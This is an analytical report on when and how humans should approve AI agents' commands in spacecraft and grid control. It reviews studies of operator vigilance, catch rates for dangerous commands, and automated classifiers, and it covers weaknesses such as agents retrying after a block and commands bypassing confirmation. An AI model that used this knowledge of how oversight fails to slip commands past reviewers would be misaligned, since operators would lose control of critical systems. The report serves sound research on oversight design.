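The placement of approval steps affects how long a task takes. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) presents a model that chooses when an agent should pause for confirmation. In an experiment, 48 people monitored AI agents and repaired their mistakes. Pausing at the chosen points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it to a single confirmation at the end. However, the model minimises time and assumes that people can correct a mistake and redo the work. A thruster firing cannot be undone, so an operator has to confirm it beforehand, even if confirming later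 would be faster.

### Whether there is enough time

Some commands can wait indefinitely. If an agent proposes recalibrating an instrument, a slow review delays the work and does little else. A command that responds to a developing problem has a deadline, and approval helps only if:

detection time + review time + transmission time < time until harm

Response time is measured from when the problem begins. Detection time includes the time telemetry takes to reach the reviewer, and transmission time is how long the approved command takes to reach the equipment.

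Mars is a difficult case because data about a problem must travel to Earth and the approved command must travel back. Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch* puts the delay at roughly four to 24 minutes each way, depending on the positions of the planets. At the longest delay, with a ten-minute review, an approved command arrives 58 minutes after the problem began. That is too late for a lander descending through the atmosphere, though a rover can often stop and wait.

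Delay can also make an approval out of date, because the spacecraft may have moved, used fuel or changed its configuration since its last contact. Eurasia Review recommends that the spacecraft and the ground compare their records after a break in contact, before any new command with serious consequences takes effect.

On 6 April 2026, the Moon blocked contact with Orion, the spacecraft carrying the Artemis II crew, for about 40 minutes. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6* reports that the spacecraft made its closest approach to the Moon during this planned blackout. No one on Earth could have approved a response to a fault during that time. The astronauts could have, because approval does not have to come from the ground. On an uncrewed spacecraft, a person would have had to approve any such response before the blackout.

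Contact can also fail without warning. Three days later, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 9*, Orion's telemetry link dropped about two hours before a nine-second thruster burn, which left time to restore contact. If a rule required approval from Earth in the last minute before a burn, every burn would depend on the radio link working during that minute.

Satellite conjunctions, or close approaches, usually leave far more time. ESA's Aeolus team had more than three days to act. Waiting can improve the decision because new tracking data refines the risk estimate, as it did for Swarm-B. This helps only until the last ground-station pass before the burn.

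Deliberate threats in orbit may develop much faster. *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion article in The Space Review, describes a hypothetical case in which another spacecraft closes in on a US warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, leaving seconds to react. The article attributes the problem to a "massive" signal delay, but a radio signal takes only about 0.12 seconds to travel between that orbit and the ground. Most of the delay would come from people studying the threat and seeking permission through the chain of command. The military could shorten this delay by letting the operator on duty decide, but a few seconds would still be very little time to judge another spacecraft's intentions.

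On the power grid, whether an operator has time to review a command depends on the control loop. PJM's dispatchers have a few minutes to choose a five-minute dispatch solution, which is enough to notice an implausible demand forecast but not to recalculate the solution by hand. After five minutes, a newer solution is available and approving the old one makes little sense. The two-second regulation signal leaves no time for review. A protective relay also acts too fast for review, because it has to trip a breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, before an operator could read the alarm.

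Bainbridge (1983) drew similar boundaries for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Operators can use manual shutdown if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator.

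### Bainbridge's objection to the human monitor

Even when there is enough time, the operator may be unable to use it well. Bainbridge's paper is the classic statement of this problem. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers did not know how to automate. These include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

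Her argument about watching relies on vigilance experiments, which show that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" and asks on what basis the operator should reject a decision if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

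Taking over is no easier, because manual skills deteriorate without use and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. Operators also need a current picture of the process, and Bainbridge observes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build one. An operator who has only been monitoring and has to act quickly must decide with minimal information. Review therefore takes longest for the operators who have the least to do under automation.

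Bainbridge wrote about operators who monitor a running process. When operators instead approve commands before execution, each proposal prompts them to look, so they don't have to watch a quiet screen for hours. But if only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, approval is still a vigilance task, because operators have to stay alert for something they rarely see.

The "impossible task" of checking a computer's decisions is also less difficult for some commands than for others. An engineer can check a proposed burn with separate orbit software, without repeating the agent's reasoning. A switching plan that the agent chose from thousands of alternatives is much harder to check. Bainbridge argues that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

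*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, contending that overseeing them wears away the abilities that oversight requires. Among other remedies, it proposes measuring how well oversight is working. An operating organisation could do this by inserting bad proposals and counting how many the operator catches. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Testing in a simulator would avoid most of that problem, though operators may be more alert when they know they are in one.

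### Approving limits in advance

The main reply to Bainbridge is that people can make their decisions earlier. Her own conclusion supports this, since she found that people are impressive at solving problems when they have time and less effective under time pressure. Engineers can authorise limits in advance, when they have time to think, and software then enforces them in milliseconds without the fatigue that affects human operators.

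Eurasia Review suggests that such an authorisation for a spacecraft should specify the permitted region or trajectory, the types of action allowed, the resources held in reserve and the decisions that need fresh approval. For example, a rover that loses track of its position could resume its route after recovering a reliable fix, but it would need new permission to enter unassessed terrain. If the limits are too narrow, a rare geological event may be over before new instructions arrive.

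Limits can also improve the approvals that remain. Suppose, again for illustration, that 190 of the agent's 200 daily commands fall within the limits and run without review, and that only one in 10,000 of these is harmful. That lets through 0.019 harmful commands a day. The other ten commands include the remaining 0.181, and an operator with time to study them catches 90%, missing about 0.018. The total is 0.037 a day, which is worse than careful review of all 200 commands (0.02) but much better than careless review (0.14). If the limits did not separate risky commands from safe ones well, many harmful commands would run without review.

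*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* would let organisations relax approval as agents demonstrate reliability. The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. As a rule of thumb, to be 95% confident that fewer than one command in 1,000 is harmful, an organisation needs about 3,000 consecutive harmless commands, which takes 15 days at 200 a day. For one in a million, it needs about three million, which would take 41 years at the same rate. This calculation assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and MIL-STD-882E rejects historical data as a basis for estimating how likely software is to fail. A good record is therefore a reasonable basis for relaxing approval of commands with minor consequences, but a poor one for commands that could destroy a spacecraft.

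People can write limits only for situations they foresee. Bainbridge made the same point about written procedures, which cannot cover every possibility and so leave the operator to fill the gaps. Eurasia Review acknowledges that a system can follow its rules perfectly even when they are the wrong rules for the flight. For example, several small burns might each be within the limit but together use the propellant reserved for an emergency. Engineers can add a cap on total propellant, but only once they think of this. A false sensor reading that misleads an operator can also defeat a limit if the software that enforces the limit relies on the same sensor.

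The government guidance recommends stopping to call an operator in uncertain cases. This works for a rover that can wait, but during a capsule's descent or a fast-spreading grid failure, the operator would have little time, no recent practice and no clear picture of what the equipment is doing.

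## Experiments on people who approve a machine's proposals

None of the results from studies of people checking a machine's proposals in cockpits, a replica grid control room and software development supports the claim that operators would catch at least 90% of an agent's harmful commands. They would catch that many if they made errors as rarely as the US Air Force test centre assumes for safety-critical work.

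### Pilots and "management by consent"

Aviation researchers call approval before execution "management by consent". In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic controllers. Each scenario contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse the proposed action or step in.

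Some of the conflicts were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself was wrong. Olson and Sarter's 1999 conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, gives the example of a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the clearance was reasonable but the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or carried out the clearance in an undesirable way.

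The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson and Sarter attribute this to the automation's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. Without a prediction, a pilot has nothing to compare the automation's behaviour with. A satellite operator could have the same difficulty. Suppose an agent proposes switching off a heater, and its script would also disable the heater's temperature alarm. The operator may check carefully that switching off the heater makes sense and still approve the loss of the alarm.

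In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that both high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation contributed to missed conflicts. Telling operators to be suspicious of an agent may therefore not make them better at checking it.

Every scenario contained a conflict, so conflicts were far more frequent than in ordinary flying. Operators could well be worse at detecting harmful proposals in a control room where such proposals are rare. On the other hand, an AI agent can explain its proposals, which the flight-deck automation of the 1990s did not do.

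### Automation bias and time pressure

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. Researchers can measure it by comparing people who receive wrong advice with people who do the same task unaided. If the people who receive wrong advice make more errors, the advice caused some of their errors.

In laboratory tests of fault-diagnosis aids, a correct aid made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. When the aid failed, a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than no diagnosis. By analogy, an agent that confidently identifies the wrong satellite component as faulty could do more harm than an agent that has stopped working.

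People may also rely on automation more when they are short of time, because it spares them work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure*, designed an experiment around this hypothesis, in which a planner matched missiles to missions and the timing requirements changed towards the end. Olson and Sarter's finding on time pressure is consistent with the hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that a pilot in a hurry may never get as far as the part of the display that reveals the conflict. The difference matters because a longer review period would help a hurried operator but do much less for one who has already decided to trust the agent.

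### Tests in grid control rooms

There was very little early evidence from power grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reported on a single participant. He worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. In each, the loss of a line or transformer caused or could cause problems such as overloaded lines or unsafe voltages, and he had to find and carry out a remedy.

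He attempted every scenario with and without an AI tool that recommended corrective actions, which he was free to ignore. With the tool he was slower in four scenarios and faster in three, but he solved one of those three from memory. The overall difference in time was not statistically significant.

The participant often avoided the tool because interpreting its advice took longer than solving the problem himself. The tool identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, and he solved every scenario without doing so. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated his trust in the tool about one point below his trust in the written procedures on a five-point scale.

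The operator's distrust of the tool is close to the opposite of automation bias. Ignoring a poor tool is sensible, but the same habit would also lead him to reject good advice. In two scenarios, his solutions changed the grid less with the tool than without it, yet he still did not come to trust it.

In another trial, the participant worked out a complete solution on a test copy of the grid, but then left out a step on the console that represented the real grid because he was confident he did not need it. Some equipment stayed outside its limits. A control system could prevent this by sending exactly the actions that the operator has tested and approved.

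Wenskovitch and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration of their method. It did not test approval directly, because the tool was an early prototype and the participant was new to the simulated grid and free to ignore the tool. One participant is also too few to estimate a catch rate.

The Dutch-German grid company TenneT now uses GridOptions, an AI tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission company's control room. GridOptions offers operators several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Its designers hope this will make operators less likely to follow the software blindly or ignore it.

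Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify the tool as leaving operators in full control. All of its users took part in a user experience evaluation, and it scored highly on almost every measure. This reception was much better than the Pacific Northwest prototype's, but operators who like a tool can still miss its mistakes.

The framework comes from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project's work up to September 2025, describes 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and procedures for assessing operators' workload and trust, but it lists no results from operators. Neither these test plans nor the GridOptions scores show how often a trained grid operator would accept a bad proposal.

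### What people approve when they use coding agents

Much more data is available on coding agents, which write software and ask for permission before steps such as running a command. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents an experiment to support the change.

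A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. They rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. At that rate, a harmful command would run about every six days in the earlier example of 200 commands a day, compared with every five days without review.

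Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check, an AI classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports how often the person and the classifier disagreed, which makes it possible to work out what a person would add to an automated check:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
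|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to accept a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%). If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that commands that get past an automated check are also hard for people to spot. An organisation that adds operator approval to an automated check should not assume that the operator will catch what the check misses.

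Anthropic had a commercial interest in the experiment's result, since it was about to change the product's default. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they do not show how many good commands either reviewer would have refused. They also do not isolate automation bias, because no comparison group judged the same commands without an agent proposing them. Some testers may not have understood what they were approving.

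Records of ordinary use suggest a similar lack of scrutiny. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. But 62% of users have either turned off the checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

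According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let an AI agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. Supervising this way resembles a veto more than approval, and it may be reasonable for reversible work. However, the interruptions do not show how well users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another reason was that the agent was slow or doing too much.

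People who are careful in general may still approve actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the comparison is between the same people's habits when reviewing code and when approving actions.

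For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A satellite team that relaxed its approval rules because operators had accepted the last 500 proposals could therefore be overestimating the agent's reliability.

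### How far the software results apply to certified operators

The 13.6% catch rate is a poor predictor of the catch rate in a control room. Grid operators are certified and train for emergencies, and a spacecraft team usually has several people reviewing a manoeuvre. The testers also had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects.

Developers can also undo much of what an agent does. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. A developer with a backup may reasonably accept some risk to save time, but might check a command much more carefully if it would use up a satellite's propellant.

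But professional training does not solve the problem. Olson and Sarter's pilots were trained on the aircraft and still missed conflicts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

The fall in the testers' catch rate over a session is probably more relevant to control rooms than the rate itself. It fits the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge used in her argument about human monitors, and it does not seem specific to software. An operator who approves hundreds of routine grid commands in a shift would probably show the same decline, though one who approves a few thruster burns a month may not. None of these studies tested satellite controllers or launch teams, so a space organisation would need to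 run its own trials.

### Which remedies worked

Asking for approval less often has the best support. The evidence includes the drop in attention over long sessions and Anthropic's finding that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. People seem to think harder about one decision that covers a whole task. However, some of the difference may have nothing to do with safety, because users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another design. Approving a plan also doesn't solve the problem the pilots had, since the machine may carry out a sensible plan in an unexpected way.

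How an organisation reduces the number of approval requests also matters. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice permits almost any action.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that tested a more deliberate version of this remedy. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI model to review each action, and others wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than either form of action-by-action review. People also explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running.

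This result gives some reason for caution about pre-authorised limits, but the participants were writing policies for a simulated day of work. Engineers who set limits for a spacecraft can spend months on them, have colleagues review them and test them on a simulator. The result is more relevant to an operator who writes a new rule at the start of a shift to reduce alerts.

Automated review did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment, but it still has weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to defeat it. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the system it was protecting, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The agent can also try another route after a refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.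 Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs, themselves.

Showing a command's likely effects along with the command addresses one cause of bad approvals, a lack of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not give enough information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how often uninformative requests cause harm, or how many problems a better display would prevent.

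This remedy suits power grids well because operators already use software that calculates the effects of an action before they take it. An approval screen could show the expected load on each nearby line after a breaker opens. The prediction would need to cover all the effects of the agent's command, including side effects the operator did not ask for, because pilots missed those conflicts most. It would also need to use data that the agent did not supply.

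Another option is to ask operators for their own judgement before they see the agent's proposal. This follows from Olson and Sarter's explanation, because it would give operators an expectation to compare with the proposal. For example, an operator could note which line is overloaded and which plant should reduce its output before opening the agent's plan. Olson and Sarter did not test this step. It would add to the review time, so it would suit a planned satellite manoeuvre better than a grid emergency.

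*When Should Users Check?* found that tasks were completed faster when an agent paused only at selected points, but this does not mean that people would catch more of the dangerous commands.

Making people aware of the risks looks less promising. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who did not. This does not show that awareness made them careless, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and grow tired of more requests. Still, it suggests that briefing operators on past accidents is a poor substitute for changing what the approval screen shows and how often it interrupts them.

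## Simulator tests of AI agents in spacecraft and grid control

The damage from careless approval depends on how often an agent proposes a bad command. The earlier examples assumed one command in 1,000. The main evidence on this rate comes from simulators, where an agent can lose a satellite or black out a grid without real damage. Published tests mostly count failed tasks rather than harmful commands, but agents failed far more than one task in 1,000. Most of the tests were small, and many used models well behind the best available in late 2026.

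### The German Aerospace Center's satellite agents

Campanelli and Hiebl's system, built around "Confirm" and "Reject" buttons, divides the work among three agents. A telemetry agent compares incoming readings with fixed rules and raises alerts. A reporting agent writes short summaries of the satellite's condition. A procedure agent diagnoses problems and proposes commands. It has four tools, for searching the written procedures, reading telemetry, asking the operator for confirmation and sending the command.

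The simulator runs NASA's flight software alongside models of the satellite's hardware and orbit. The published test goes as follows:

1. A person at the simulator reduces the output of one solar panel, for example by half.
2. The battery starts to drain. The telemetry agent raises an alert when the voltage reads 23.5 volts, below the 24-volt threshold.
3. The operator asks for a diagnosis. The procedure agent finds that the solar array voltage is also low, although the satellite is in sunlight, and concludes that the satellite is generating too little power. The written procedures suggest switching off non-essential equipment.
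4. The operator asks how to do that. The agent finds the right command and proposes turning off one switch, with its reason.
5. The operator clicks "Confirm", and the agent sends the command.
6. Telemetry shows that the switch is off and that the battery is draining more slowly.

The operator reads the diagnosis and asks for a remedy before the confirmation request appears. This gives the operator something to compare the command with, which the pilots Olson and Sarter studied often lacked.

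The test was a single demonstration, and Campanelli and Hiebl leave measuring success rates to future work. It was also an easy case, because the person who created the fault knew the right answer and the agent's library contained a matching procedure. The published account of the agent's reasoning mentions "the recently simulated panel degradation", which no agent would know about on a real mission.

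The model's standing instructions require confirmation, but it uses separate tools to request confirmation and to send the command. Unless other software links the two tools, a model that did not follow its instructions could send a command without requesting confirmation.

Li (2025), in *Developing AI Agents for Satellite Operations*, proposes that the agent only choose from a database of command procedures, so that it could not invent a command sequence. Each procedure would list the state the satellite must be in beforehand and the state it should reach afterwards. Engineers could review the chosen procedure and its expected result before it ran.

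### EUMETSAT's agents for procedures and anomalies

EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite organisation, has tried using agents to help maintain its mission control software. *Maintenance lifecycle of mission control applications* (Vicente, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that can work with mission control systems and satellite simulators, but does not describe an approval step for any of them.

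Fiona turns a chat request into a call to the right tool, such as starting a simulator or reading a parameter. In one of three published examples, it invented the parameter's value. The researchers attribute this to a long conversation history and the limits of the 32-billion-parameter model, which runs on local computers. An invented reading could mislead an operator just as a faulty sensor could, so an approval screen should take its numbers directly from the telemetry system.

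Alex follows flight control procedures, the step-by-step instructions for operating a satellite. For the published example, the researchers fixed the order of the steps in a file so that Alex would not stray from it, and replaced the real tools with stand-ins, which they argue did not affect the outcome. The example shows little about how well an agent chooses commands, because the procedure already specified them.

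Sara investigates software anomalies by trying to reproduce them. In one example, it checked that a simulator was running, fetched the logs and searched them for the reported problem. In another, it correctly identified a request that its tools could not handle. In the third, a user reported that a function for injecting data packets into the mission control system was broken, and Sara tested this by injecting a packet and reading a parameter. These steps are sensible, but three selected examples cannot show how often Sara fails.

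### LLMSat and later spacecraft tests

*LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an older test with more runs, put a language model in charge of a spacecraft without human approval. The spacecraft orbited Saturn's moon Enceladus in the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program. The agent received a mission brief and could use an autopilot, alarms, scientific instruments and a radio link to mission control. Maranto ran each mission five times.

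| Mission | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Take a temperature reading below 100 km | 4 of 5 | One reading taken at about 147 km |
| Take two readings in different orbits | 2 of 5 | One reading taken too high; one spacecraft escaped the moon's gravity; one run confused the two readings |
| Recognise that the software cannot land to collect a surface sample | 3 of 5 | One run fired the engine before finding this out; one planned a manoeuvre and then went to sleep |

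In the failed temperature run, the data the agent had just received included the correct altitude, so more information on the screen would not have helped.

The software also blocked any planned manoeuvre that would take the spacecraft below 50 km. This limit held, and in one run the agent settled for 51 km. But the software did not block manoeuvres that would take the spacecraft out of orbit around Enceladus, and in one run the agent lost the spacecraft with such a burn. An operator shown the predicted path would probably have rejected that burn.

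Success fell as the agent's log of actions grew. Maranto suggests that the model may lose track of a long log, or that longer missions may be harder to plan. Newer benchmarks test memory and planning separately. *AstroMemBench* (2026) uses 2,240 cases to test spacecraft agents' memory, including whether they can resume a task at the right step. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) tests mission planning, with problems such as scheduling repeat observations of 24 to 32 targets over 48 hours. *SatMend* (2026) covers a different task, in which agents on the ground prepare software repairs for satellites that are only sometimes in contact.

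### The grid competition with a limited attention budget

Power grid researchers have compared agents in a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which an agent controls a simulated grid and tries to avoid a blackout as demand and generation change. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) explains that the agent can reroute power cheaply by changing how lines connect at substations, or pay to change the output of power plants. After each action, the simulator calculates the new flow on every line. Most of the agents are specialised programs rather than language models. According to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026), the leading methods have moved from learning by trial and error towards tree search, which looks several moves ahead.

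No person approves these actions, but in the 2021 edition, an agent also scored points for warning a human operator when it was about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

The competition used 24 simulated weeks in five-minute steps on a third of a standard 118-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point). An agent could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours.

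The organisers treated the operator's attention as a budget of at most three points. Each alarm used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent with less than one point could not raise an alarm. Each alarm also had to name one of three areas of the grid.

The ideal warning came 35 minutes before a blackout, which the organisers considered enough time for an operator to study the problem. Warnings within the last 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count. For a valid alarm, the score was:

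alarm score = 100 × (1 − ((lead time − 35) / 25)²) × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the correct area and about 0.67 for a wrong one, so an alarm 20 minutes ahead earned 64 points with the right area and about 43 with the wrong one. These figures use a squared formula because it matches the published scores, although the printed formula falls off linearly. An agent that avoided a blackout earned 100 points, and one that had a blackout without a valid alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

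The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. In six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agent warned too late, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line. In the seventh, the agent warned 75 minutes before the blackout and then used up its budget.

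The valid alarms would also usually have sent an operator who trusted them to the wrong area. By calculation from the published scores, only one of the nine named the right area, while random guessing would have got about three right.

The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, a much lighter load than approving 200 commands. This arrangement could spare operators the long runs of routine requests that wore down the testers in Anthropic's experiment. But it could not be the only safeguard, because there were three blackouts in 24 weeks with no usable warning. A real grid would not fail at that rate, because the opponent made the simulated weeks unusually hard.

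Marot and colleagues also found that warning of failure gets harder as the agent gets better. They added simple alarm rules to an agent that did nothing and to one that took corrective action. Over 24 monthly scenarios, the rules gave 14 successful alarms for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. Improved rules raised these to 21 and 13. An overload nearly always leads to a blackout if the agent does nothing, but a capable agent fixes many overloads, so the rules wasted attention on problems it was about to solve.

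No real operator took part. Timely alarms were scored as useful, but nobody tested whether a person could prevent the blackout in the time left.

### Language-model agents on simulated grids

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested whether an approval step works. They connected language models to a digital twin, a software model of the Greek transmission network. The language models can use nine tools, which retrieve data, display the network, run simulations and start forecasts. The line outage simulation and two forecasting tools need approval. None of the tools changes real equipment, so the tests measure the approval step rather than the agent's skill at switching.

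When the model proposes one of these actions, software outside the model issues a single-use token. The token is tied to the user, the session, the tool and the exact settings, and expires after five minutes by default. The action runs only if the operator approves it with that token.

In the main test, the agent attempted 118 tasks five times each and completed 93.7% of the 590 runs. No restricted action ran without approval, either in this test or in a comparison of four models with 1,416 runs in total. When the researchers switched off the approval step, all 45 actions that needed approval ran without it, so the protection came entirely from software outside the agent.

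The token does not check whether a proposal is correct. In three of 60 ordinary approval runs, the agent proposed an outage of one power line when the request named two. At that rate, an operator reviewing 200 proposals a day would have to catch about ten mistakes. A script played the operator in these tests, so they provide no evidence on whether a person would catch such mistakes.

The same software also inserts every number in an answer directly from the simulation results, which prevents invented readings like the one Fiona produced. When the researchers removed the whole protective software layer, the results fully supported the numbers in only 39.2% of answers.

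In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), software rather than a person checks the plans. One agent plans a fix for overloaded lines or unsafe voltages, another tries it on a copy of the simulated grid, and a third checks the result. If the plan fails or creates new problems, the system reverses it and plans again. The researchers report that the system performed better on three test networks than the methods they compared it with. But one of the agent's options is to add a battery at a chosen location, which an operator on duty cannot do.

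GridDebugAgent, described in the tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), works in a similar loop. In one example it needs two rounds to repair the grid after a line outage. The tutorial counts a repair as successful only if the simulation reaches a solution with no violations, meaning no voltage more than 5% from its normal value and no line above its rated load. It separately counts every case that ends with fewer violations than it started with, even if some remain.

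Zero violations is a useful minimum standard, but a plan can meet it by cutting off customers, which the Pacific Northwest prototype recommended too often. Zhang and colleagues instruct their planning agent to try switching first, then batteries, and to cut demand only as a last resort. The agent might not follow this instruction, so a separate limit on how much demand it may cut would be safer.

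Other researchers restrict the kinds of action a model can propose. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a model suggests which lines to open after a utility has switched off others to prevent wildfires. It can only open lines, up to a set number, and it writes its plan in a format that software can check. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), a language model helps train a separate controller. The model suggests changes to substation connections, a simulator tries them, and the better ones become training examples for the controller.

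People who have time and know the subject can catch many errors that agents miss. *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026) reports on agents that ran technical studies of a synthetic 2,000-bus Texas grid. The authors found ten errors in the agents' logs and reports. The agents' checks caught two, an agent reported another, the authors' oversight caught six, and a review of a report caught the last. In one case, the agents treated a genuine runaway in the simulated grid as a numerical glitch.

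The catch rate of six out of ten errors is not comparable with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The ten are only the errors that somebody found, and the authors were experts who were studying their own project and were not limited to a few minutes.

### RAND's simulation of many AI users

Each of these tests runs only one AI system, even if that system contains several agents. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, models a grid on which many companies use AI.

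The model is a mathematical game and contains no actual AI system. Its players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much consumption to take on. The working paper calls them "operators", but they are companies rather than control room staff. Each player's payoff depends on its own costs or benefits and is reduced by a penalty if total supply and demand do not match.

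At each turn, the model picks a player at random to choose a new action, unless a network fault has cut it off. The player usually picks a good action but sometimes a bad one:

probability of action a = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u(b)) over all available actions b

Here u is the payoff, and a higher T makes the best action more likely. Players with AI could choose any action, while players without it could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers set this limit because they assumed that people cannot evaluate every option and prefer to avoid large changes.

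The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting. When one or three generators and the same number of aggregators used AI, the combined payoff rose steadily to about −15,000, where zero is roughly the best possible. When six or more of each used AI, the payoff rose faster at first, but a growing number of simulations then fell towards a stable outcome of about −4.5 million. RAND's public summary quotes the paper's description of a system that performs well "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold".

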